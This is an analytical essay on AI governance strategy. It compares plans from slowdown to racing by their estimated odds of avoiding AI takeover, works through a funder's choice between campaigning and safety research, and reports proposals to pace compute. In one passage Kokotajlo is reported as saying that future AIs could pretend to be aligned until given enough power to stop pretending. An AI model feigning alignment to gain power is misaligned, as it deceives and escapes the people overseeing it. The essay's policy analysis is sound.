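| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
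|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shut it all down | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The last column gives the range across five of the authors, and the other figures are Lifland's medians for a plan that begins in early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Much of the difference comes from the amount of safety work, which he expects to be 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A.

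The authors recommend the plan they consider one of the least likely. All five think Plan D is the most likely, and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gives it a 50% chance. In late July, 80,000 Hours reported a slightly higher range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it".

Kokotajlo soon became more hopeful. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August, said that since the Hugging Face attack Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo called *Pacing the Frontier* "really encouraging" because, as he saw it, a thousand employees had told their companies not to choose Plan D. But Plan A gained only three of the ten points Plan D lost, so his confidence that somebody would slow the race seems to have risen much more than his confidence that the United States and China would do it together.

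### Where a unit of effort does the most good

Plan A's low probability is a weaker reason than it seems for working on something else. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% without an enforced international agreement and 10% with one, and that the chance of getting one is 5%. A funder can put one unit of effort into either campaigning, which would raise the chance of an agreement from 5% to 8%, or safety research, which would lower the risk in worlds without an agreement from 30% to 29%.

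Campaigning: 3% × 20 points = 0.6 points.

Safety research: 95% × 1 point = 0.95 points.

The funder should choose safety research, even though an agreement would reduce the risk by twenty times as much if it happened.

The starting chance of an agreement has little effect on which option is worth more. If it were 18%, as Kokotajlo believes, and campaigning still added three points, the research would be worth 0.82 points instead of 0.95, which is still more than campaigning. To match the research from a starting chance of 5%, campaigning would have to raise the chance to 9.75%. If it added only three points, even an agreement that removed all of the risk would make campaigning worth 0.9 points, still less than the research's 0.95.

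The ranking also reverses if the risk without an agreement is higher than about 42%. *AI 2040* can support either ranking, depending on which co-author's estimates are used. Lifland's medians imply a 75% risk of an AI takeover under Plan D and a 28% risk under Plan A. If we take Plan D as the world without an agreement, making Plan A three points more likely reduces the risk by 1.4 points, so he should prefer campaigning. Kokotajlo puts the risk under Plan D at 90%, which means campaigning reduces the risk by about 2 points. Greenblatt puts it at 45%. The co-authors' estimates for Plan A range from 19% to 30%, so with Greenblatt's figure campaigning reduces the risk by between 0.45 and 0.78 points, which is less than the research does.

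If takeover is the only concern, Greenblatt has even less reason to hold out for a deal with China, because he puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, which is already within the authors' range for Plan A. Larsen and Kokotajlo put that risk at about 70%. Greenblatt still thinks Plan A is worth pushing for. Plan A is also meant to prevent a war and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and these figures don't cover those aims.

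People who disagree about the risk usually disagree about the research too, which widens their disagreement. Soares, who doubts that current methods can work at all, should expect research on them to achieve far less than one point. Amodei should expect more from the research and less from an agreement. Neither can predict with much confidence how much a campaign would influence two governments, because nobody has yet won an agreement of this kind.

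These calculations describe a single unit of effort. The tenth million dollars spent on the same problem usually achieves less than the first, so a large funder should probably support both. An interpretability researcher with no talent for politics should give more weight to their own skills than to anything in the table.

### What is worth doing under both framings

Some work raises the chance of an agreement and also lowers the risk if there isn't one. Suppose a unit of effort on verification and transparency adds 1.5 points to the chance of an agreement, half as much as campaigning, and also lowers the risk without an agreement by 0.8 points, because outsiders spot some dangerous experiments. In the original example, it would lower the overall risk by about 1.05 points, more than either of the specialised projects. The numbers are invented to illustrate how work that isn't the best at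 either job can be the best overall.

IFP, a Washington think tank, made 23 policy recommendations in August 2026, citing the July statement. It wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. Someone who hopes for a halt and someone who only wants the option of a short slowdown could both support these proposals. They would disagree about another of IFP's recommendations, that Congress should make sure companies can build data centres in America. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on building them.

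In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that coordinating a slowdown will take a long time, so people must begin before they need one. He did not think one was needed yet. A person can therefore oppose a pause today and still want engineers to start work on the equipment for one.

Domestic limits on how companies use their chips might suit both sides as well. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, offers four options:

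1. a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally;
2. minimum shares of compute for serving customers, perhaps 70%, and for transparent safety work, perhaps 25%;
3. a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
4. a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

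The second option is stricter than it looks, because the two minimums would leave only 5% of compute for capability research. Kokotajlo's request to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September was a little milder. He wanted the leading companies to cut the share of compute they use for AI research and development from about half to around 10%. His rough guess is that research with a tenth of the compute goes about a third as fast. If so, cutting the share from 50% to 10% would slow progress to a little less than half its current speed, and cutting it to 5% would slow it to about a third.

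The companies could sell the compute that this frees, so they would lose much less than by shutting down. In November the AI Futures Project followed up with two proposals, one to pace AI by reallocating compute and one for verified disclosures of how companies allocate it. An inspector who can confirm those disclosures already has much of the information a treaty would require.

Some kinds of transparency, however, are useful under only one framing. Disclosing what share of a company's chips goes to research is useful under both, because it helps a regulator and tells a rival almost nothing. Publishing training methods, as Plan A requires, may be worth the risk for the sake of oversight if AI development is going to continue in many countries. For someone who wants to stop development, publishing them is a serious mistake, because anyone can copy them.

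### Whether to ask for less than you think is needed

People who think only a halt is enough can still support all of these smaller measures, but they disagree about whether to ask for them. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky promoted responsible scaling policies, although he would have preferred a worldwide stop. Critics of those policies argued that when people ask for less than they think is necessary, they make a halt harder to win.

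The critics' worry makes sense, because most politicians can't judge the danger and have to go by what worried experts ask for. If people who fear extinction ask for audits, a senator will reasonably conclude that audits are enough, and anyone who asks for a halt will look like an extremist. Experts who keep quiet about wanting a halt also mislead one another, since each may think that hardly anyone else wants one. They are like the train passengers in William James's example, who let a few bandits rob them because none knew that the others would have fought back too.

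Supporters of modest requests can point to *Pacing the Frontier*, which would have lost many signatures if it had contained the word "stop". It also inspired policy proposals from outside the industry within about a month. Greenblatt makes a related argument for Plan A in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly, and that a poor version could develop into a better one.

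Kokotajlo sides with the critics, at least in principle. He thinks it is good to "recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander recalls Kokotajlo explaining that the plan is meant to be a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

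But Plan A involves some compromise of its own. It says it is "sympathetic to Plan S" and that Plan S might be the better plan. Yet Axios' *First look* (2026) attributed to Plan A the view that people can't stave off superintelligence and can only slow it down. A reader of that article wouldn't guess that Plan A took a shutdown seriously. The critics of 2023 had warned of this kind of result.

The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before its release, objects to another concession. He thinks the plan's emphasis on the race with China has reinforced a harmful idea. He would rather deny that it is a race, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team wanted to start from policymakers' existing views, but that Ngo may be right. Mowshowitz has always hated the race framing too, but he predicts that most people would dismiss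 the plan as unrealistic if it ignored the distrust between the two countries.

Soares shows that it is possible to support Plan A while being candid that it is not enough. He calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but says he doubts it would work as written. He fears that people working with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers and then push ahead. Still, he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

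The best way to handle the dispute seems to be to support a weak measure while saying that it is weak. People who do this cause much less of the damage the critics describe than people who hide what they believe. Careful wording may also achieve less than writers hope. Mowshowitz observes that most people never read a plan like this and reduce it to a few phrases, beginning with "We should slow down AI development." If careful wording won't keep the readers who dislike that sentence, a writer may as well tell the others what she thinks.

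Candour has drawbacks too. If an expert says that only a halt will save humanity, officials may stop inviting her to discuss anything else. Neither approach has yet produced a binding limit on the speed of AI development.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who expects AI to advance much more slowly. Patel expected a debate, but the two agreed about far more than he thought they would.

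Kokotajlo and Erdil differed most on whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, though in August he thought it would probably take longer. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicts AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

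There is evidence for both views. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a test of how much AI agents can improve an existing model by training it further. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026, which is fast progress on a real part of AI research. But Frazier pointed Kokotajlo to research by Sayash Kapoor and others, who found AI still poor at coming up with original research ideas. Kokotajlo replied that even his earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, didn't have AI doing this until mid-2027.

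Both men considered the gap between 20% and 50% fairly small, and thought that at either figure civilisation needs a plan that makes sense. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. The funder's calculation helps explain why they agreed. If an intelligence explosion is less than half as likely, campaigning and safety research both become less than half as valuable, but their ranking doesn't change.

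Their other major disagreement could change that ranking. They differed over how AIs will treat people once AIs greatly outnumber and outthink us, and how much we can infer from today's AIs mostly seeming nice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that current AIs are not aligned, and that later ones could pretend to be until people had given them enough power to stop pretending. If the niceness carries over to later AIs, the risk without an agreement may be well below 42%, and helping careful developers is the better investment. If it doesn't, an agreement is worth much more.

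The dates also affect which plan is worth preparing. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, which would be too late if Kokotajlo is right about 2027. The most useful measures would then be ones that American companies and officials could start within months, such as moving compute away from AI research and protecting model weights from theft. If Erdil is right, the United States would have more than a decade to negotiate with China, but a halt that began now could also collapse during the many more years before it was needed.
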